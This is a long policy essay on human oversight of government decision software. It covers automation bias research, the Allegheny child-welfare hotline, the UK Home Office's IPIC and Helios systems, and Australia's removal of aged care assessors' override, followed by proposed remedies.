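People may also follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. A reviewer who thinks young men lie about their earnings might accept the software's refusals of young men without checking them but check pensioners' payslips, and her overall override rate could still look healthy.

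Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both tendencies in three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received a prediction in an education setting, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more closely than the expert in any of the experiments, which therefore found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily if it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it was attributed to the algorithm or the expert.

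That pattern did not reappear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently exposed officials' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm, had made them more wary. If so, vigilance depends partly on recent news and might fade as people forget the scandal.

Training may help as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

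Doctors did much worse at a task more like the one Ana's reviewer does. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and were about as likely to miss an omission as a false statement. The SNAP simulation assumed that reviewers would catch 80% of errors. If they caught 30%, they would make 24 corrections per 100 flagged cases instead of 64.

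Small mistakes are especially hard to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and detected 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right. That comparison is hard to interpret, because an expert who recognises bad advice may rightly keep her own rating. The detection figures are more worrying for Ana, because the $1,400 income in her file is believable.

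The legal and policy debate often starts from Green's (2022) *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a broad review of such evidence that also examines 41 policy documents. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

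Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them. In experiments, automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations of a recommendation sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong.

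Green makes a strong case against assuming that a human will improve the result. The evidence is weaker support for a decline over time, because a person who accepts bad advice in a single session may have been just as likely to accept it on her first day at work. Some of it also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again. Unlike Ana's reviewer, someone reviewing those predictions can't look up the answer.

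### Hotline workers who caught the errors

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, noticed when their software was wrong. They decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combined hundreds of pieces of government data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

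A technical fault then corrupted some of the data used to calculate the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Setting this up as an experiment would have been unethical because real children were at risk.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those given it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound. After a home visit, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

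This is encouraging, though the workers still followed most of the mistaken mandatory labels. Some of the families with these labels may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't take into account. Workers may also have preferred an unnecessary visit to the risk of leaving a child in danger, and they had to persuade a supervisor to override a label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call themselves and had the time and access to check the original records. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read those records. The tool gave no explanation of its scores, which might inadvertently have helped. A neat summary of the data could have revealed the fault, but it could also have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the records.

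That study also suggests why experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust machines too much. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where there is a fact to discover. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Checking Ana's income is a diagnostic task, so her reviewer may be more prone to over-trust than someone predicting a family's future, even though an income is much easier to check than a prediction.

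The hotline workers were trained before their software was launched, but the longer a system is in use, the fewer such workers remain. If 15% of an agency's reviewers leave each year, only 44% of those who once decided claims by hand remain after five years, and 20% after ten. The newcomers have only ever seen files with the software's proposal at the top. Green cites a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on how automating parts of a job can erode people's skills and make the remaining parts harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers hired after the launch would catch as many errors, but they can't tell from their data.

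Reviewers who are in the habit of reading a system's output can sometimes catch mistakes without any special skill. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a set of interviews about AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and noticed that it was badly wrong. The participant thought the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

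### Time, targets and blame

The checking condition includes harm to claimants, but the reviewers who do the checking don't suffer that harm. If a reviewer skips Ana's payslip, Ana loses the money and the reviewer has ten more minutes to meet the day's target. A conscientious reviewer will still care about Ana, but acting on that concern is harder when the agency counts only finished files.

A reviewer's time per file depends on decisions that she doesn't make. If she has 40 files to review in a working day of six hours and 40 minutes, she can spend ten minutes on each. If her manager raises the target to 80 files, she has five. If instead two reviewers in her team of five leave and the other three take over their files, each file gets six minutes. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely more on decision software.

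Caseloads can also rise because the software really has improved. Managers see that reviewers change few results, so they move some reviewers to other work. The others have less time for each case, so they catch fewer of the remaining errors and change even fewer results. A manager who watches only the override rate could reasonably take this for further improvement and may cut the team again.

Blame can lead reviewers to intervene more or less often. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, which weakens automation bias. But if an agency asks reviewers to justify every override and never asks about the proposals they accept, a reviewer worried about blame has good reason to accept, because she can say she followed the system if the result is wrong.

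That defence doesn't always work. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed its human operators, and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Green, who recounts the case, argues that such blame lets the people who chose the system escape responsibility. Blame might make the next detective more careful, or it might just teach staff to keep their paperwork in order.

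Managers can also shape how much authority the software seems to have. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that leaves the final say to caseworkers, according to its entry in a government algorithm register. The paper argues that caseworkers may feel compelled to accept results that they or their managers regard as neutral and objective. This is plausible, but it is based on earlier literature and an analysis of the register, not on observation of the caseworkers.

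### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration enforcement steps, including preparations for removing them from the country. It applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. The department piloted it in 2016 and began testing a live version in October 2018. In evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Home Office said that the wider programme saves staff from searching for the next case or action, so they can spend more time on casework.

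The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training materials through freedom of information requests and describes them in a complaint to the ICO (Privacy International, 2025). A caseworker looks at tabs on matters such as the person's family, vulnerability and barriers to removal, consults other Home Office databases, then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

A caseworker can accept the tool's recommendation without explanation. To reject it, she must give a reason, which she picks from a menu in the version for removals, and update other systems so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again. In the removals version, she has five days to reverse an acceptance and 20 days to reverse a rejection, so she has longer to move a case towards enforcement than away from it. In the version for sanctions, which can lead to other departments stopping someone's benefits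 or charging them for medical treatment, a notice tells managers to inform the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected".

If rejecting the system's recommendation takes two minutes longer than accepting it, a caseworker who rejects ten of her 40 daily cases loses 20 minutes a day. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations under "punishing targets and casework backlogs", but gives no figures for either.

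Much of this design has innocent explanations. According to the training materials, reasons for rejection help the Home Office find problems in its rules and data, and a team should hear about a sudden run of rejections in case a rule has gone wrong. In the sanctions version, managers also sample accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either decision. The department maintains that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that nothing happens after an acceptance until someone enters the action in another system.

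Both accounts could be true. The Home Office may want its staff to reject bad recommendations and still have built a screen on which rejecting takes more effort than accepting. It could get the information it needs by also asking for a short reason when a caseworker accepts, but caseworkers with a long queue might soon give the same reason every time.

Another Home Office tool limited the options it presented to caseworkers. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool helped officials review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Privacy International, it could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but never ending the monitoring, so caseworkers had to think of that option themselves. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, although a 2024 letter about one man's case still referred to such a tool.

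Privacy International filed the complaint, which covers both tools, on 18 August 2025, and Computer Weekly reported it. The Home Office seems to have kept IPIC so far, as *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October report for the Open Rights Group, still lists it among the tools that the department is trialling or using.

### Causes that show up over time

A constant cause can explain why reviewers rarely intervene, but not why they intervene less than they used to. If the screen added two minutes to rejecting a recommendation in 2018 and still does in 2026, that delay alone hasn't caused a decline. It could contribute to one if caseloads grew, because two minutes matter more to a reviewer with five minutes per file than to one with ten. Automation bias alone doesn't explain a decline either, because people show it within a single laboratory session rather than only after years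 of reviewing.

The Allegheny study is unusual because it followed a real office from before the tool's launch until 17 months after it. Workers had investigated 58% of the calls that the model would have labelled mandatory, and the figure rose to 71% once they had the tool. The tool raised the rate in the month it launched, and the increase persisted. The study reports no gradual rise in compliance after that, but 17 months may be too short to see one, since few of the original staff would have left.

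Organisational changes can also lead reviewers to intervene less, as a recent British case shows. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office replaced a border control system with Helios. A dedicated team had corrected errors in people's records in real time, but under Helios users could no longer amend records and had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how the department launched Helios without a dedicated way to make those reports.

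In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The department had also told staff not to include personal information when reporting an error, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. Border officers got a temporary reporting system more than a year later. People were wrongly held for extra checks because of inaccurate data. The 87 requests suggest that staff were still noticing errors and trying to fix them, so their psychology had little to do with the decline in intervention.

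Each cause should leave a different trace in an agency's records:

| Cause | What the records would show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix faults | Few errors in files that reviewers left unchanged | Plausible, but agencies rarely re-examine such files |
| Errors become rare | Reviewers catch a falling share of the errors that remain | A one-off experiment with images |
| Automation bias | Reviewers miss errors from the first month onwards | Many one-off experiments, with mixed results |
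| Loss of skill | Staff hired after the launch miss more errors than their older colleagues | Mostly inference |
| Less time per file | Missed errors rise after a staff cut or a higher target | Studies of time pressure |
| Rejecting takes more work | Rejections drop when the screen changes | The design of IPIC, without before-and-after counts |
| No power to correct | Corrections stop on a particular date | Before-and-after findings on Helios |

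Several of these causes will often operate together, but ordinary staff turnover lets an agency isolate at least one of them. If new and experienced reviewers handle similar claims on the same screen, with the same target, and only the experienced ones notice repayments like Ana's $300, the new reviewers probably never learned to read a payslip.

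## How Australia's aged care assessors lost the power to override

A reviewer who has learned to spot mistakes still needs the authority to correct them. Australia's aged care assessors visit older people who want help to keep living at home. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept the funding level that a computer program calculates for each person, even if they think it is wrong.

Assessors lost the power to override because the government decided they would not have the final say, not because anyone stopped reading files. The department that runs the program told them about the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal emails, talking points and reviews released under freedom of information law, describes in some detail how it did this.

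### From a visit to a funding level

The software is called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor works through a questionnaire with the older person and can add results from up to 11 clinically validated tests. The IAT then places the person in one of eight ongoing classes of the Support at Home program, in the Commonwealth Home Support Program (for people with simpler needs), or in neither. A separate algorithm sets a priority category for Support at Home. Finally, an assessment delegate, an official with the legal power to decide, issues the decision.

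The classification algorithm has three layers, which assess in turn what the person can do, how well their needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the national auditor (ANAO), accurately describes the algorithm as rules-based, but the third layer relies on regression equations, formulas whose weights come from data on earlier cases.

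Suppose Joan, who is 84, has Parkinson's disease. While her tablets are working, she can dress herself and make lunch, but by late afternoon she can hardly get out of her chair. The tool puts her in class 3. Her assessor, who visited at four o'clock, thinks she belongs in class 4.

This could have happened in two ways. The assessor may have ticked "dresses without help" when "needs some help" was more accurate, and correcting that answer might be enough to move Joan up. Or every answer may be right, but the formula gives too little weight to symptoms that come and go. In that case, correcting answers won't help her, and somebody has to be able to override the result.

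Of the five arrangements for sharing a decision between software and officials, the IAT is closest to the pre-filled letter. The decision depends heavily on the assessor's answers and very little on the delegate's signature. The quality of those answers probably varies. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate committee that around 24% of IAT assessments took place over the phone. An assessor who phoned Joan at ten in the morning would have had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

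### How the override disappeared

In 2021 a royal commission into aged care recommended replacing the two existing assessment programs with a single process. The department tested the new questionnaire for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on.

Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25 without determining them. It thought it prudent to run such systems for a period before they directly affected funding. It did not review the model itself, and its scope excluded whether the system would work well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker". It also urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

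Fewer than 3% of assessments included the scales for incontinence and depression, so each scale covered at most 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants didn't meet the criteria for taking them. Even so, a formula built on these data relies on few examples of people with those problems.

Early guidance on the tool promised assessors an override. The government dropped that plan before the 2024–25 budget, when the tool had not yet been in ordinary use for a full year. The consumer site Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at Senate hearings, nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout, and the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

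The department's defenders can point to the 22,002 assessments in the trial and to more than 200,000 in 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. The two accounts are compatible because the 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data for an algorithm, which is different from testing whether the finished algorithm puts people in the right class when nobody can correct it.

The last step came with the new Aged Care Act. The department planned to email the assessment workforce on 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect, about a new edition of its manual. Under the new edition, assessors could still override the tool to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term care, such as the pathway for people near the end of life, but they "should not use the override function" to change someone's class of ongoing home support. The email gave the example of a change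 from class 3 to class 4, which Joan's assessor would want to make.

The talking points describe this as a clarification. But the department also drafted answers to questions it expected, and one of those questions begins, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

The override button stayed in the software, with a prompt for the assessor's reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise any overrides outside the guidance with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts, which the ANAO says are worth $1.5 billion over five years. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Joan's assessor might therefore have been technically able to put her in class 4, but the assessor's employer could then expect to hear about it from the department that pays it.

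### Law, consistency and money

The department's first reason was legal. The Act requires delegates to set classes according to criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules, and the department reads section 81-10 of those rules as prescribing each class so exactly that a delegate can't approve any other. In *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026), an opposition senator objected that section 81-10 doesn't mention overriding. He sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and said the committee had heard no suggestion of guidelines that would prevent overriding.

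That objection is not very strong, since criteria set out in a rule bind officials even if the rule doesn't say so. One of the released emails is a bigger problem for the department. In it, an official wrote on 19 October 2025 that the rules include the first two layers of the algorithm but not the regression equations in the third. If so, it is less obvious that the rules alone determine a single class for each person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, has nevertheless concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

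The government drafted the rules, so the legal reason explains why assessors are not allowed to override the tool now, but not why anyone wanted to take that power away.

Consistency is a better reason. The department wants people with similar abilities and needs to receive the same funding, and they may not if every assessor can adjust the result, because some assessors are more generous than others. A daughter might persuade an assessor to move her father up a class, while a man with the same needs and no family stays in the lower one. Human changes don't reliably improve results either, as the maths prediction experiment found. The department is also right that assessors still exercise judgement, because they choose the tests and the answers that the tool uses.

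But if the formula undervalues symptoms that come and go, it will consistently give everyone like Joan too little. The new system was also inconsistent from the start. Officials told the Senate committee that people who already had home care packages were not reassessed when they moved to Support at Home, because that "was not practical". Two people with the same needs can therefore get different funding if one was assessed under the old process and the other with the tool.

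The released papers, which are heavily redacted, do not give cost as a reason for limiting the override. But the department has said elsewhere that aged care funding is limited and that standardising assessments is a way to share it fairly, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department also intended to use the trial data for budget costings. Spending is easier to forecast if only the tool can set a class. Assessors who have just visited someone at home would probably override upwards much more often than downwards. If the total budget is fixed, more money for Joan means a longer wait for somebody else.

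This worry is legitimate, but critics of the tool tend to ignore it. It would justify limiting the number of overrides or checking them afterwards. It is a weaker argument for banning them, because a ban also prevents corrections that everyone would agree with.

### What 989 requests for review can show

An older person who disagrees with a classification can ask the department in writing to reconsider it, within 28 days of receiving the decision. The department received 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 it had finalised 541 of them, with the outcomes that Aged Care Guide reports:

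| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Critics of the tool can leave out the last two rows and say that the department changed 59% of the decisions it ruled on (132 of 224). Defenders can compare the 132 changes with everyone the tool assessed, which makes the rate about one in 900. That rate assumes assessments continued at the pace of 2024–25, which would mean roughly 117,000 in the seven months from November to May.

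The error rate among all applicants probably lies between these two figures. The 59% is probably far too high, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have been given too little. The one in 900 is probably too low, because many people with a wrong result never ask. They may be too ill to write a letter within 28 days, or may assume that the assessor who visited them chose the class. The 448 requests still open could only have raised the one in 900.

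Individual review outcomes are also hard to interpret. The department may vary a decision because the assessor recorded a wrong answer or because new medical evidence arrived, even though the algorithm could have worked as intended. If the department's reading of the rules is right, it presumably also binds the officials who carry out reviews. An affirmed decision might then mean only that the answers were correct and the software calculated the result correctly. Joan could lose her review even if every official who handled it agreed with her assessor.

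The withdrawals are the largest group and the least informative, because some people may have got a new assessment instead, while others may have given up or died.

The rise from 170 to 989 is better evidence that something changed, though it doesn't isolate the effect of losing the override. The program and the law were also new, and people learned from heavy press coverage that they could complain. Some of the increase may be disagreements that an assessor would once have settled on the spot. If so, removing the override moved some of the human work from the assessment to the appeal, where it takes longer and is available only to people who ask for it.

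Other evidence has similar limits. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. If even a few are sound, they show that the tool can go badly wrong. But providers chose them to make a case, and providers earn more when their clients get more funding. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among several features of the program, including long waits and higher prices, that are "all too often accelerating decline". The Inspector-General is independent and has less reason to exaggerate, but her list does not separate the harm caused by the tool from that caused by the waits.

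### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the minister

In April 2026, HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* reported that the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the tool but not its algorithm. The Ombudsman later opened a formal investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* supported. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt.

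Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override, co-sponsored by the Greens and the independent David Pocock. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. An override that works only upwards would help Joan, but it would not correct results that place people too high, and it would add to spending, which the department presumably fears. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment.

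The Senate passed the bill although the governing Labor Party voted against it. On 2 July, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised a new layer of intervention for contested decisions. The government would design it over the winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review.

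A month after passing the bill, the Senate defeated the government again. *Labor humiliation*, an Australian Greens press release, describes this as a vote to scrap automated aged care assessments and mentions a rapid review of the algorithm. The Senate can't change the law by itself, because a bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The tool was still in use when the Ombudsman reported in October.

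The department first made it easier to correct answers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026), published on 29 June, has new guidance for delegates on returning a completed IAT to the assessor for amendment. A function for editing answers followed in August. These changes help people in the first of Joan's two situations, where the assessor ticked the wrong box, but not in the second, where the answers were already accurate.

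The assessor may still be tempted to edit the assessment, using the hidden freedom that Jorna and Wagenaar described. If she has learned which answer moves people from class 3 to class 4, she could get Joan the right funding by recording something false about her. In the department's data, the formula would then appear to work well for people like Joan, whereas an open override with a stated reason would have left evidence that it doesn't.

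A later change allows human intervention only where a result is "clearly incorrect". That might apply to a bedridden woman found ineligible for any help. It probably wouldn't apply to Joan, because reasonable assessors could disagree about whether she belongs in class 3 or class 4, even though a difference of one class adds up to a lot of care over a year.

The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, its main finding was that the assessment system was administered unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produce a result, and the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one on explaining automated decisions and one on having a body to audit them. The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received a wrong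 one.

According to the report, the IAT was a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, the official who wrote about the regression equations had told colleagues that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because someone with the equations could follow how the tool reached Joan's class, but the public did not have them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the release, but it was not yet clear whether an outside expert could use the information to reproduce a result.

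The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. These grounds are broader than the "clearly incorrect" test and, unlike the Senate's bill, the recommendation does not seem limited to raising someone's class. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

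In early December 2026, an assessor who disagrees with the class of ongoing home support set by the tool still can't replace it. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of how the tool sets classes and priorities is due to report in the first half of that year. Kate Chaney's bill would bring back a human override as part of a general rule for high-risk decisions.

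### What applicants were told

The department published the limits on the override in the new manual on its website. The manual is written for assessors, and the current edition runs to more than 440 pages. Senator Scarr found the ban on page 37 of a user guide for the assessors' online portal, after doing what he called "some research". An applicant in her eighties would be unlikely to come across either document.

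Joan would have more reason than most people to misjudge the human's role. Ana had only a name at the bottom of a letter, but Joan has spent an afternoon with a trained assessor who asked about her medicines and watched her try to stand up. She would naturally assume that the assessor's opinion counted, and up to a point it did, since it shaped every answer. But if the assessor told her on the way out that she clearly needed more help, she might reasonably expect to get it.

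Almost eight months after the tool became binding, the June 2026 edition of the manual added a note for assessment organisations on explaining the tool's outcomes to older people and updated the guidance on the reasons given in decision notices. If a notice explained Joan's class by listing her recorded abilities, she could catch a wrong answer. But she might waste her 28 days trying to persuade the assessor or the delegate unless the notice also said that neither could choose a different class.

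When the new privacy policy duty starts on 10 December, the department may well list classification decisions as assisted, because its internal papers state that delegates make them. For ongoing home support, that would mislead readers about who chose the result.

### A decline, but not with age

Whether this case shows human intervention falling after a system is established depends on what counts as the system. A new assessment tool, program and Act replaced the old assessment form and home care packages. If these changes created a new system, it began with a smaller human role than the old one, and comparing the two would not show a decline within a single system.

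The IAT, however, was already in use in 2024–25, and the instructions about overriding it changed in November 2025, so assessors' authority shrank while the same tool was in use. Any description of their powers based on the early guidance then became false, although assessors still made the same visit and asked much the same questions.

There is no sign that experience with the tool caused the change. If assessors had overridden it less and less because they rarely found anything to correct, the department could have argued that the power was no longer needed, but the government dropped the general override before the 2024–25 budget. With more than 200,000 assessments that year, a disagreement rate of just 1% would have produced more than 2,000 cases in which a trained person thought the tool was wrong. A panel of clinicians could have examined a few hundred of them. The released papers contain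 no count of such disagreements.

The same choice is coming up in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. Under planned changes, an assessor would record a person's support needs and a set method would turn them into a budget. As in aged care, the human judgement would come before the calculation. In August 2026 the Senate passed amendments to the scheme. Butler says in *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* that they clarify how support determinations work and add safeguards for people who need continuous care. Participants whose needs are poorly captured by the questionnaire will depend on whether someone can still change the budget after it is calculated.

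## Keeping human review real and notices accurate

Restoring the override would help Joan, whose assessor already thought class 3 was too low, but not Ana, whose reviewer could have granted the claim but never opened the payslip. An agency has to choose remedies that address its own weakness. Most remedies fail in a predictable way if the agency adopts them alone.

### Choosing the cases a human sees

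An agency that lets software decide routine claims and refer unusual ones to officials pays for fewer reviews, and its officials may stay more alert because a larger share of the files they read contain a problem. There is little evidence that this is worthwhile. The simulation of US food assistance, for example, was based on the assumption that most of the software's flags would point to real errors.

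Referral fails when the software doesn't recognise an unusual case. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists as a myth the belief that systems reliably hand cases over to humans. Most systems can't accurately detect when a case is beyond their limits, so they may continue processing one that a person should take over. The software handling Ana's claim never reads payslips, so it can't detect anything unusual about the claim.

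Claimants can fill part of this gap by referring their own claims to an official. A question on the form such as "Does your pay include anything besides wages?" would have sent Ana's claim to one. The agency can also refer a random share of the claims it would otherwise automate. If it automates 70,000 claims and refers 2% of those at random, officials read 1,400 files, which takes about 470 hours at 20 minutes each. If 1% of the automated claims are wrong, the sample should contain about 14 errors, which is enough to reveal a problem but not to fix it. In Rhineland-Palatinate, officials gave random cases no more attention than ordinary ones, so a separate team should probably review the random cases.

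A stricter rule lets software grant claims but never refuse them. Canada's immigration department roughly follows this rule: its software can find a routine applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. This reserves officials' attention for people who might be refused, and it adds little work where most claims succeed. But it guarantees only that an official signs each refusal, as happened in Ana's case, and not that the official properly reviews the claim.

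It also needs a clear line between favourable and unfavourable decisions. Joan's class 3 funding is a grant, but it is less than she needs. If software wrongly grants a claim, the claimant may face a debt years later.

*Rethinking the Loop*, a report on US public benefits (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), suggests that agencies consider presuming a positive decision when they can't provide timely oversight. A backlog would then cost the agency money instead of leaving claimants without it, so managers would have a reason to hire reviewers. But the presumption could be expensive. Suppose 5,000 proposed refusals are waiting, 95% of them are correct, and each claim is worth $200 a fortnight. The agency would pay $950,000 a fortnight to people who don't qualify and $50,000 to people who do. The presumption makes more sense when delays are short or the software's refusals are often wrong.

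### Power, time and reasons

A reviewer who can correct only the inputs could help Ana but not Joan, so reviewers also need the power to change the result. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to document the limits of this power, for example whether staff can assign a completely new level of care or only adjust it by a certain margin.

Reviewers should also be able to act without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding a result should not harm a reviewer's career where an organisation measures throughput. Suppose approving a result takes five minutes, overriding it takes 15, and the agency ranks reviewers by the number of files they close. Each override then puts a reviewer two files behind. Counting an override as three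 files would remove this penalty.

The evidence on whether overrides help is mixed. Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many of their software's errors, while people predicting maths scores became slightly less accurate when they could change the recommendation. An agency can allow overrides and have a second official re-examine a random sample of them afterwards. Green suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities.

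Individual overrides are a poor way to deal with a recurring fault. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. They want senior staff to correct the system so that caseworkers don't have to keep adjusting its decisions. If the Australian formula undervalues symptoms that come and go, Joan's assessor needs to override its result this week, and the department needs to change the formula before it is used to assess someone else like her.

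These measures don't help if reviewers have no time. Protecting the time for each review prevents managers from absorbing a growing caseload by cutting the minutes spent on each file. If referrals rise from 30,000 claims a year to 45,000, 20-minute reviews take 15,000 hours instead of 10,000, which requires about three more officials. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff numbers grow with caseloads, and that agencies be extremely cautious about adopting AI if they lack the staff to oversee it in the long term.

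Protecting time for review is probably the most expensive of these remedies. Setting a total amount of review time works better than setting a minimum for each file, because some files need far longer than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software development, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available. If a competent reviewer needs longer than the deadline allows, the case shouldn't be in a human queue. The evidence for protecting time comes mostly from studies of time pressure, so each agency would have to test how much time is enough.

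Agencies can also make accepting a result as much work as rejecting it by requiring a reason for both. The Home Office's immigration tool requires one only for a rejection. ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, recommends logging what reviewers considered as well as what they did. Reviewers could still enter a stock phrase such as "evidence considered" in every case.

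A factual question is harder to answer without looking at the documents. If the question on the screen is "What does the payslip list besides wages?", Ana's reviewer has to open the payslip to find "$300, tools". Such questions would also fit guidance that the Dutch data protection authority published in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

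An agency could also have reviewers record their own view before they see the software's proposal. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly report that wrong advice sways staff less if they have already made their own judgement. Doing this for every file would use up most of the time the software saves, but the agency could do it for one file in ten.

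Those files would also help reviewers keep their skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes US rules that require workers in other jobs to have practised recently. A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and an operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

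Some evidence suggests that practice without AI matters. After hospitals introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in effort or the mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

### Making the agency prove that its checks work

Green doubts that better training and screens could fully repair human oversight. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making their own. He proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify doing so and get approval from the public or an elected body.

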